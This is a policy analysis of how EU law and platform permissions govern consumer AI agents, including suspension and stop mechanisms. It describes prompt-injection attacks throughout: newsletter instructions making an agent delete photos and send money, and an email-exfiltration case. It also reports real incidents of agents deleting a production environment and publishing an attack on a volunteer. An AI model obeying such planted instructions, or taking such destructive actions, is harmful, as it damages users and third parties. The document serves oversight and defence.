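The outcome matters less to private users than the headlines suggest, because the dispute is about how long before a model's release the Act begins to apply. Nobody disputes that it covers a model running inside a product on sale. The Commission's October requests concern what the companies' own tests did to other organisations. Only its August question about monitoring use has so far dealt with what happens in a user's inbox.

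### Does this amount to oversight of consumer use?

Chapter V would have been most likely to help the household whose agent deleted the family photographs and paid 900 euros to a stranger if the agent had run in the model provider's own app, on a model with systemic risk. The provider would then have had to test the model before release and monitor it in that app afterwards. But it would have monitored the model to judge whether systemic risks were acceptable, and one household's loss has almost no bearing on that.

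The incident rules probably would not help either. The loss matters a great deal to the family, but it is hard to call it serious harm to property when the categories listed alongside it are deaths and failures of critical infrastructure. It is also not a loss of control under the Code, which uses the term to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A stranger hijacked the agent for a few minutes, and the user could have closed the app at any time had they known. The company could therefore have complied fully with Chapter V without noticing, stopping or reporting the deletion.

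The opposing argument is that hidden instructions rarely target one person, so the losses can add up. Suppose the same newsletter reached 100,000 users of the same model, and each lost 900 euros. The total loss of 90 million euros could well count as serious harm to property, and the attack might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The model provider, which would have processed every copy of the newsletter, would then have to report the incident and propose corrective measures. The Commission could also press it to make the model more resistant to hidden instructions. This would make later users safer, including those whose individual losses would not have interested a regulator.

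The text also provides some support for this argument. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists both cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little. Where one company provides both the model and the agent, the AI Office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices such as manipulation for the finished product. Individuals can report suspected infringements by such a company through an online complaint tool.

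The argument is good for attacks on that scale, but a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and weaker models are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. A provider could say that this vulnerability is an ordinary product defect rather than a systemic risk. The Commission could answer that only a capable model gets access to so many people's money, but it has not yet had to make that argument.

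The argument also supports much weaker protection for the individual than for the public. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies what share of a model's traffic a company must examine. A company that checked one session in a hundred would see about 1,000 of the 100,000 hijacked sessions, easily enough to recognise a campaign, but it would have a 99 percent chance of missing the attack if the newsletter had reached only one user. Both results are consistent with competent monitoring of systemic risk. Even in the large attack, most victims would have lost their money before anyone recognised the pattern.

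The AI Office cannot make up the difference either. It supervises companies, mostly through documents and meetings, and does not monitor agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. The office is also small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

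Of an overseer's five functions, Chapter V requires some observing and some correcting afterwards, both for the benefit of the public at large. It does not require the model provider to set a spending limit for a particular user or to halt that user's agent. Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office and the national authorities, but not to tell the affected user, such as someone who has lost their photographs.

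## The agent provider's product duties in the EU

The company that sells a finished agent has duties of its own, whoever developed the model inside it. Under the AI Act, these duties are heavy if the agent is classified as high-risk and light otherwise. Two general product laws, one on cybersecurity and one on consumer safety, apply to products whether or not the AI Act classifies them as high-risk.

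### When an agent is high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product's safety. The second is to be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

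Almost nothing a consumer agent normally does is on that list. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens job applications is high-risk while one that summarises meeting notes is not, even if both are built the same way. An assistant inside a toy will usually not be high-risk under the product route either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, a system that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

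General assistants are harder to classify because they have so many uses. A parent might ask a personal agent to rank applicants for a childminding job. Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants involves profiling. The agent's status therefore depends on whether its provider intended this use, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation.

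The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A company that advertises its agent as able to run a whole household, and forbids recruitment only in the terms of service, might therefore be selling a high-risk system.

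The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, expects that providers may find it difficult to exclude high-risk uses successfully, since many openly market their products for recruitment or legal research. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft to mean that human involvement has no effect on the classification, so asking the user to confirm each step would not keep an agent out of the high-risk category either.

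The Commission's reading fits the Act's text poorly. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider" and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse separately, so it is odd to infer that a provider intends a use because it failed to rule it out. The reading would also make many general assistants high-risk, although the same draft calls the category limited and proportionate. The guidelines will not be binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. For now, an assistant is probably not high-risk if its provider excludes the listed uses clearly and everywhere, but a provider that markets its assistant for everything runs a real risk of having it classified as high-risk.

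If the exclusion succeeds, a literal reading of Article 25 could make the parent a provider. The article can place the provider's obligations on a third party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, and the exemption for private use covers only the obligations of deployers. An authority seems very unlikely to enforce this, so in practice nobody would be held responsible for the ranking under the Act.

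### After a high-risk agent is on sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, under a written post-market monitoring plan, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The monitoring data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26 obliges deployers, but not private users, to pass on relevant information.

A company that runs a consumer agent on its own servers has plenty of data, but its logs seldom show which actions were wrong. A business customer's accounts department might report that the agent had paid a fraudulent bill. The provider could ask private users to report mistakes too, and the Commission could recommend this. In the Omnibus, the European Union dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template and told the Commission to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

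Providers must also monitor how an agent's behavior changes. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot comply with the Act if it starts to use its tools or memory in new ways that its provider cannot trace, because the provider cannot show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, "in collaboration with the reporting deployer, where applicable", and inform the authorities.

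Private users are not among those the provider must inform. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that even the definition of a recall refers to a system "made available to deployers". This omission probably matters little for stopping an agent, since Article 20 lists disabling separately from recall. But users may find that the agent no longer works without learning what it did before the company switched it off.

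Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines are similar to those the Code of Practice sets for model providers, with a general limit of 15 days from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This period can therefore start when a hospital discovers that its system has harmed a patient, but if a private person discovers the harm, it starts only when the provider learns of it, which may never happen.

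The Act is also vague about hidden instructions. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the attacks the Act names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, do not include prompt injection. They add that the duties to address misuse fall on model providers, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity requirements. The first objection is a little harsh, because Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and a newsletter with instructions hidden in white text fits that description. But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover an ordinary inbox agent.

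### The dates and the supervisor

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed part of the Act, but they have no practical effect until the law classifies systems as high-risk. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared by then.

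The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Muse and Claude Duet both appeared in 2026, so they would start out exempt even if they counted as high-risk. But companies constantly update agents, and replacing the underlying model would presumably be a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for products they still develop.

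The Omnibus also settled who supervises such products. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive authority over an agent if the agent's provider, or another company in its group, developed the model. There are exceptions for regulated products and some sensitive uses. The office also supervises AI built into a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT agent, while a small firm that sells an agent built on an unrelated company's model normally answers to a national authority.

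The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and make the company's commitments binding. It can also impose fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of an infringement can only ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. If such an agent is high-risk, its provider also sends serious incident reports to the AI Office, which has an advantage over separate authorities because it can compare the reports with what it knows about the model.

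### What already binds ordinary agents

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that about 85 percent of AI systems would face no obligations under it. Consumer agents are usually subject to some, because Articles 5 and 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

The European Commission considers two of the practices prohibited by Article 5 especially relevant to agents: harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It says that providers may need to design safeguards into their agents to comply. A shopping agent that used deceptive pressure to make a confused elderly user spend their savings could fall under these bans. An agent that follows malicious instructions in a newsletter probably would not, because the newsletter's sender manipulated the agent, which did not itself manipulate its user.

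A newer ban, in force since 2 December 2026, comes closer to requiring oversight. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". In the recitals, the European Union suggests that a provider that keeps control of its system through a platform or web interface could follow and report misuse. The ban on using AI for this purpose applies only to deployers, so a private user is exempt from it, though not from criminal law. The provider must therefore respond to misuse by people who are not deployers. Lawmakers have not written a similar rule for agents that delete files or send money, though it would not be hard to do so.

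Under Article 50's transparency rules, the provider must design the agent so that people who interact with it directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must also generally mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Omnibus did not postpone Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of older systems had until 2 December to mark generated content. Nannini and colleagues extend the transparency duty to everybody an agent's actions affect, including a stranger who receives its email. This would benefit a plumber negotiating with somebody's agent more than the agent's owner, who already knows that it is AI and gains little protection from being told.

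### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements" that can connect to a device or network, including software sold without hardware. The Act's duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which for an installed agent is normally the agent provider, and they apply whether or not the user is a professional.

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. It must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and offer a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities. The product must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to it, unless the user opts out. These records are the nearest equivalent in a consumer product to the logs that a deployer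 must keep. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on sale. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The same initial deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how they can limit the damage.

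Suppose the newsletter that led to the deleted photographs and the payment of 900 euros had reached an agent installed as a phone app. Once the agent's provider had reliable evidence that an attacker had exploited a vulnerability in its product, it would have had to report this and tell the user, even if there was only one victim. The AI Act would probably not require the model provider to do either for such a small loss.

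Susceptibility to hidden instructions is less certain to count as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems wide enough to include it. But from December 2027 manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and OpenAI admits that its defences against prompt injection do not eliminate the risk. Taken literally, the definition and the ban together might keep every agent that reads email off the market. The requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so authorities will probably accept good safeguards, but companies have little guidance on what is good enough. Nannini and colleagues report that none of the 17 product-specific standards being prepared under the Act covers AI products.

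The Cyber Resilience Act also does not oblige a manufacturer to watch each user's agent. The reporting duty concerns security problems and begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of one. If the agent had deleted the photographs because it misunderstood its owner, with no attacker involved, the defect would be serious but the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report.

### The General Product Safety Regulation

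Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has required manufacturers to give consumers a public channel for complaints, investigate those complaints and keep a register of them. A manufacturer that finds its product is dangerous must take corrective measures, warn consumers, alert the authorities and, if necessary, recall the product. It must directly contact the affected consumers it can identify. In a recall, it must normally offer consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. It must also report accidents in which the product caused death or serious harm to health.

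These duties supply much of the information that the AI Act expects from deployers, but only for risks to health and safety. The recitals take a broad view of health that includes mental well-being. The regulation could therefore cover an agent that orders the wrong medicine or switches off the heating in an elderly person's home. It would hardly cover the lost photographs, and the 900 euros are purely a financial loss. (Compensation is a matter for liability law.)

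Whether the regulation covers software is disputed. It defines a product as "any item" meant for consumers or likely to be used by them, and does not mention software, whereas the revised Product Liability Directive expressly does. However, Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies parts of the safety regulation to products with digital elements, which include software, for risks that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. The AI Act's recitals also describe the safety regulation as a safety net for product-related AI that is not high-risk. For an installed agent, the arguments for coverage are stronger than those against it.

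### Cloud-only agents and other doubtful cases

Both laws concern products, and an agent available only through a website looks more like a service. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. The cloud software behind an installed agent therefore usually counts as part of the product. If nothing is installed, the cloud software has no product to support, and the Act's recitals exclude such websites. Other EU rules on network security may still bind the company, but they protect its service as a whole and do not treat the agent as a consumer product.

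| Agent | Cyber Resilience Act | General Product Safety Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Installed app using the provider's own model in the cloud | Covers the app and the cloud processing it needs | Probably applies, for health and safety only |
| Installed app using another company's model | Covers the app; the rented model is probably outside, though the manufacturer must consider the risks it brings | Probably applies, for health and safety only |
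| Agent available only through a website | Probably does not apply | Disputed, since the agent resembles a service |
| Free open-source agent run at home | Depends mainly on whether somebody supplies it commercially | Depends on the same question, and on whether software is a product |

An agent's susceptibility to hidden instructions comes largely from its model, which makes rented models an awkward case. The agent provider cannot retrain another company's model, but it can restrict what the agent is able to do, for example by letting it read mail but not delete files.

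The Cyber Resilience Act's boundary around websites is also awkward, because the Act may protect someone who opens an agent in a phone app but not someone who opens the same agent in a browser. In practice, the browser user will often benefit from the same repairs, since both use the same servers. A company could probably avoid the Act by offering its agent only through a website, but this would make it harder for the agent to reach the files and apps on the user's device.

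## Suspending, restricting and updating agents remotely

EU product law can require a company to disable or repair a faulty agent, but it mostly leaves the company to choose how. Its options range from refusing a single payment to withdrawing a model that many other products depend on. Most are forms of remote suspension, in which a company halts an agent, an account or a feature without any action by the user.

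### From one action to a whole model

The table lists the main steps, roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are typical, and a company that has not prepared for a step will take longer.

| Step | Who can take it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one action | Agent provider; model provider, through a refusal; affected service | At once | The agent, which may try another way |
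| Pausing a task | User; agent provider | Usually after the current step | Requests already sent; other tasks |
| Revoking an access token | User; agent provider; the service that issued the token | Between seconds and about an hour | The agent, with its other accounts and anything it has copied |
| Disabling a tool | Agent provider; the tool's maker | Minutes in the cloud; longer if users must install an update | The agent, with its remaining tools |
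| Suspending an account | Agent provider; model provider | Seconds or minutes | Orders and payments already made; agents on other accounts |
| Changing or withdrawing a model | Model provider | Minutes or hours to return to an older version; often weeks to train and test a better one | Downloaded copies; agents on other models |
| Disabling installed software | Host platform | When the device next checks for instructions online | Any part of the agent that runs in the cloud |

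Blocking an action can prevent a loss without disrupting anything else, but a person or program must recognise the action as harmful before it happens. The agent can also try again. If it cannot delete a folder through the storage company's developer interface, it may delete it through the company's website. Disabling a tool has the same weakness, since an agent without a payment tool may still be able to fill in a payment form in a browser.

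A pause normally takes effect between steps. The agent's software can block the next step, but it cannot withdraw a request that has already reached a bank or a hotel.

An access token is a digital key that a mail or storage service issues when the user connects an agent, which lets the agent in without the user's password. Cancelling the token shuts the agent out of that one account. This takes effect immediately if the service checks each request against its current records, but some services issue tokens that work until they expire, often an hour later. If the user gave the agent a password instead, there is no token to cancel, so the user has to change the password or the service has to recognise and refuse the agent. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that US banks have begun blocking third-party agents from customers' accounts, even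 where customers supplied the login details, while exploring forms of controlled access.

Suspending an account stops all the agent's work under it, and the number of people affected depends on who holds the account. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news article compiled partly from user comments, reports that a business with 3 million users lost access to Anthropic's models overnight. It does not name the business, so the figure is hard to check.

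A change to the model reaches every agent that uses it, including those that were working well. (An update can also affect who is liable for a defect, a question for product liability law.)

Host platforms limit agents mainly through permissions granted beforehand, but they can also disable software after the user has installed it. Removing an app from a store is a weaker step because it prevents new installations but usually leaves existing copies in place. Even disabling an app may not stop an agent that runs on its provider's servers. The app is then only an interface, and the servers still hold the access tokens and can keep processing the user's inbox.

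Broad steps, such as withdrawing a model or closing a business customer's account, mostly protect later users because companies are rightly slow to take them. Only narrow steps are likely to be quick enough to help someone whose agent is already going wrong.

### Why none of this reaches downloaded weights

An open-weight model can run on a user's computer without contacting anybody, so the developer has no account to suspend or server to switch off. The developer can take the files off its website or end the licence, but existing copies still work, and other people may have posted theirs elsewhere. It can also publish a safer version, but only the user can decide to install it. An operating system could block the program that runs the model, but another program can load the same weights.

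Other companies can still limit what the agent can access. If the mail and storage companies revoke the agent's access tokens, an agent on a home computer loses access to those accounts but can still use local files and anything else the user has connected.

Lawmakers have run into the same limit. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the final text limited this to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The European Commission can order a recall under the AI Act, but an order addressed to the developer does not delete copies stored on other people's computers.

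### Stopping halfway

The stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to halt a system "in a safe state". A circular saw is reasonably safe once its blade stops, but an agent halted while arranging a trip may have paid for the flight without booking the hotel, which can leave the user worse off than if it had finished or never started.

Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward, although agents that place orders and execute transactions may take irreversible actions. They cite two incidents in which stopping the agent a minute later would not have repaired the damage. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

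Databases avoid half-finished work by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works when one system controls every step. Booking a trip involves an airline, a hotel and a bank, which have no shared system, so someone has to reverse each step separately by cancelling a booking or asking for a refund, and the company may refuse.

In the example of the newsletter, suppose that the agent first paid a genuine electricity bill, then read the newsletter, deleted the family photographs and finally sent the 900 euros. The result of a halt depends on when it comes:

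- After the electricity bill, nothing bad has happened yet. But if the agent has not recorded the payment, it may pay the bill again when the user restarts it.
- Partway through the deletion, some of the photographs are in the storage company's bin. Many services keep deleted files for about a month, so the user can probably restore them, unless the hidden instructions also told the agent to empty the bin.
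- After the transfer, stopping the agent does nothing for the money. An instant euro payment arrives within ten seconds, and the user's bank can then only try to get it back.

In a safe state for this user, the agent could take no further action, but the user could still open every account and see what the agent had done. A company can easily lock the user out if it suspends the whole account in response to the attack. The user then cannot restore the photographs, and the storage period may run out during the appeal.

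Agent providers can make a halt less damaging by planning the order and timing of an agent's steps. An agent can reserve a room before paying for the flight, move files to a holding folder before deleting them, and wait an hour before paying a new recipient. The provider must also decide whether a stop takes effect immediately or after the current group of steps. If the agent has misunderstood its task, letting it finish a booking may cause fewer problems than stopping it partway. A hijacked agent has to stop at once and should not try to undo its own actions, because the hidden instructions that hijacked it are still in the text it is working from.

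### Who must provide a stop function

Most consumer agents will probably not need the stop button that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, because few of them are high-risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not make up for this. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code of Practice does not discuss model-level emergency stops or other specific ways to control agents. They also doubt that Article 14 would work well for agents, since it assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time.

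Microsoft AI has drafted its own rules for its MAI models. It opened the draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for a six-week consultation on 14 September 2026, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide records of their actions from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. If a model could complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

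The stopping condition is the most useful of these rules for a private person because it does not depend on anyone watching. An inbox agent with permission to work for 20 minutes would stop after 20 minutes even if its owner was in a meeting. The time limit would not have saved the photographs if the agent had read the newsletter in the second minute. Another clause in the draft might have, though it only describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave. It gives the content of files, web pages and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model that followed it would not treat an order in a newsletter as an instruction.

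Hennis notes that Microsoft is not yet using the draft code in training and that a revised version, due towards the end of the year, is meant to guide development from 2027. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts or uses, so whether it applies to a feature of a Microsoft product depends on which model runs that feature. It ranks the policies of the business that builds a product above the preferences of the product's users.

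Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Both documents address the danger of a model that evades human control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks this danger as "loss of control", which it defines much as the Code of Practice does. Overseeing a model requires that it accept being shut down. But in the newsletter example nobody tried to stop the agent, and neither code assigns anyone to do so.

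### The suspensions of 2026

Companies do cut off consumers who use agents, but in the best-documented cases of 2026 they did so to protect accounts from hijackers or to enforce their own terms. None of these cases began with an agent harming its user.

On 28 November a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that the developer lost the account while trying to complete an identity check required to use Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Google restored it within a day. In a statement on 30 November, Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that it had nothing to do with AI use. Automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse had flagged the account. Google promised to let more people resolve such suspensions themselves by text message.

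Google also said that when somebody misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns the user first and then disables only that service. This policy is sensible, but it did not help this developer because a different system had caught him. Sharma observes that he had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only an appeal form.

Another developer complained that weekend that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. He did not report losing his whole Google account, but a restriction on one service had spread to two others.

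OpenAI's users reported a wave of deactivations three weeks earlier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) that they included subscribers who paid 200 dollars a month, and that some had received no warning. One user learned that OpenAI had linked his account to another it had closed earlier. He denied ever having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Another user lost access to notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT. Replying to a complaint on the company's forum, OpenAI's support team said users should appeal through the link in the notification email or, if they had not received one, through the official form or the help centre. The team did not give a cause, and OpenAI had not published the number of people affected when the article appeared. 新浪网 reports that software selected the accounts in batches and that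 the likely triggers included resold access and shared payment cards, but this explanation does not come from OpenAI.

A third case directly involved a consumer agent. 新浪网 relays an earlier report that Google had banned hundreds of paying subscribers for using OpenClaw, saying that "malicious" use was degrading the service for others. The report is plausible because Antigravity's terms allow Google to suspend access when somebody routes an Antigravity login through outside tools. The banned subscribers had presumably chosen OpenClaw because they wanted an agent that Google did not control.

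Neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed how long its systems took to flag the accounts in the November cases. The cases show that companies can suspend large numbers of users quickly when they want to, but not that they can recognise a hijacked agent in time to help its owner.

### What the user can demand

In the EU, Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and services generally covers people who pay for a consumer agent or provide personal data in exchange for it. Article 19 limits how a company may change a service it supplies over a period of time, except for changes needed to keep the service in conformity, meaning in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect. The company may make any other change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

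If the change does more than minor damage to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. This right does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms.

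These rules are poorly suited to emergencies. Suppose the agent provider discovers the newsletter attack and switches off payments for all its customers. Article 19 has no express exception for emergencies, and advance notice would give the attacker more time. The provider's best argument is that an agent that pays strangers on instructions planted in a newsletter is not in conformity, so switching off payments is a necessary security measure and falls outside the article. This is convincing for the few days it takes to repair the fault, but much less so if payments are never restored. Paying bills was part of what the customers bought, so in that case they should be free to leave.

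Article 19 does not directly govern the suspension of one person's account. A wrongful suspension is better understood as a failure to provide the promised service, for which the consumer can claim remedies such as a lower price for the time lost. For one day of a subscription that costs 200 dollars a month, that reduction would be less than 7 dollars. Compensation for a missed payment or a lost diary depends on national law. EU law on unfair contract terms offers some further protection, since a clause may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without either reasonable notice or serious grounds.

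The directive also lets consumers who end a contract retrieve content they have created, but it has no equivalent rule for when the company closes the account. Data protection law partly makes up for this by letting suspended users request a copy of their personal data, which would normally include a diary. The company usually has a month to respond.

Companies sometimes have good reason to act before giving notice. If a thief has taken over an account, a warning may reach the thief. That does not justify withholding the reason from the real owner afterwards, since people cannot properly contest a suspension without knowing what caused it.

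Mistakes are also unavoidable at this scale. A service with 100 million users that wrongly flags one account in 100,000 each month will suspend 1,000 innocent people. If it disables only the agent's payments, most of them will merely be inconvenienced. If it closes an account that also holds their email and photographs, they may be unable to reset their passwords for other services, and therefore unable to stop the agent themselves.

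## How operating systems, browsers and app stores limit agents

A host platform can limit an agent without knowing what the user asked for, because it controls the agent's access to files, apps and websites. Its basic tools are isolation and permissions, which are much older than agents. Google, Apple and Microsoft have been adapting them to agents since 2025.

### Isolation and permissions

A phone runs each app in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The app can use its own files, but a trusted part of the system controls access to the contacts, the camera, the screen and other apps' data. To use any of these, an app must declare the permission in advance and then request it. For sensitive resources, the system shows the user a dialog that the app cannot alter. The user can agree, refuse or limit the access, such as to a few chosen photographs, and can revoke it later. The system reserves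 some permissions for particular apps, and the user cannot grant them to others.

Android, for example, has tightened its limits on screen recording. Up to Android 9, apps with special privileges could capture the screen silently. Since Android 10, an app needs the user's consent unless it holds a permission that Android reserves for certain system software, according to the Android Open Source Project's *画面読み取りの制限*.

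Browsers similarly isolate websites, so a page on one site cannot normally read what the user has open on another. Desktop computers have restricted programs less, and a traditional Windows program runs with most of the rights of the person who starts it.

### Why agents strain permissions

Apps normally request permission for a particular resource. This works well when a torch app asks for the user's contacts, because the user can see that it does not need them. But a mail agent has a good reason for almost everything it asks for, and the danger is in how it combines them.

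Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session from the company's June developer conference, describes an attack that requires only an agent's permission to read mail and open web pages. A user asks for a summary of an email. Instructions hidden in the email make the model open a web address chosen by the attacker with the email's text attached, which sends the text to the attacker.

Apple refers to the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Apple extends the third element to any action with side effects, such as deleting a file. An agent that tidies an inbox and pays bills needs all three to be of much use.

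A developer raised the same problem on Apple's forum in *pre-action policy hook before multi-step App Intent / Siri AI perform()*. The developer argues that sandboxes and one-time permissions do not deal with agents that move data between apps or keep retrying, and asks for a checkpoint before every action. The system could then allow the action, warn the user, require confirmation or refuse, and it would keep a receipt on the device.

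An agent that operates the screen also inherits the user's rights, because it taps and types in apps where the user has already signed in. In a browser, it can carry information between sites that the browser keeps apart. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent free to visit any site would in effect bypass that isolation, and that this is especially serious when the user is logged in to many accounts.

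### Declared functions and screen control on Android

An agent on an Android phone can work in other apps in two main ways. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* distinguishes them by who is in control, which is the app's developer with AppFunctions and the phone's preinstalled assistant with Computer Control.

An AppFunction is an action that a developer makes available to agents, such as creating a calendar entry. If the developer of a photo app offered a function that creates albums but none that deletes them, an agent following hidden instructions could not delete albums through AppFunctions. Google (2026) introduced the feature in February as an early beta. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an agent needs a special permission to find and run these functions, and as of May only trusted testers could use them with Gemini.

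Declared functions limit single actions better than sequences of actions. In one of Google's examples, a user asks the agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent reads text that somebody else wrote and then acts on it in another app, which is also how the newsletter attack works.

Android's Computer Control framework lets an assistant operate apps through their ordinary screens, without changes by the apps' developers. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains that the assistant requests a session with up to six apps, and the system asks the user for permission. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display while the assistant takes screenshots, decides what to do, and sends taps and text. The user can take over at any point. Only assistants preinstalled by the phone's maker can use the framework. This keeps out most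 malicious agents but also most competitors, and some lawmakers want to restrict such preferential treatment.

Google further limits which apps Gemini can operate in this way. The feature started in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks. In *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found that Google's servers send phones a list of permitted apps. The list had 114 entries on 12 November, up from 106 two days earlier. The other 20 in the title's total were test entries on an experimental version of Android. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so an imitation with the same name does not qualify. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy. Since the list comes from a server, Google could presumably remove an app without waiting for a system update. But phones need Android 17 to receive the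 list, and ケータイ Watch's *「Android 17」正式版の特徴とは* (2026) reports that Google did not release Android 17 until 16 June, starting with its own Pixel phones.

The user can choose one of three settings, which are always allow, ask every time and do not allow. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that someone who chooses "do not allow" can still use Gemini with Connected Apps, which have separate settings. During a task, Gemini may hand over to the user to enter passwords or payment details or to complete a transaction, and it "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. When Siddiqui ordered food, Gemini filled the cart and left the payment to him.

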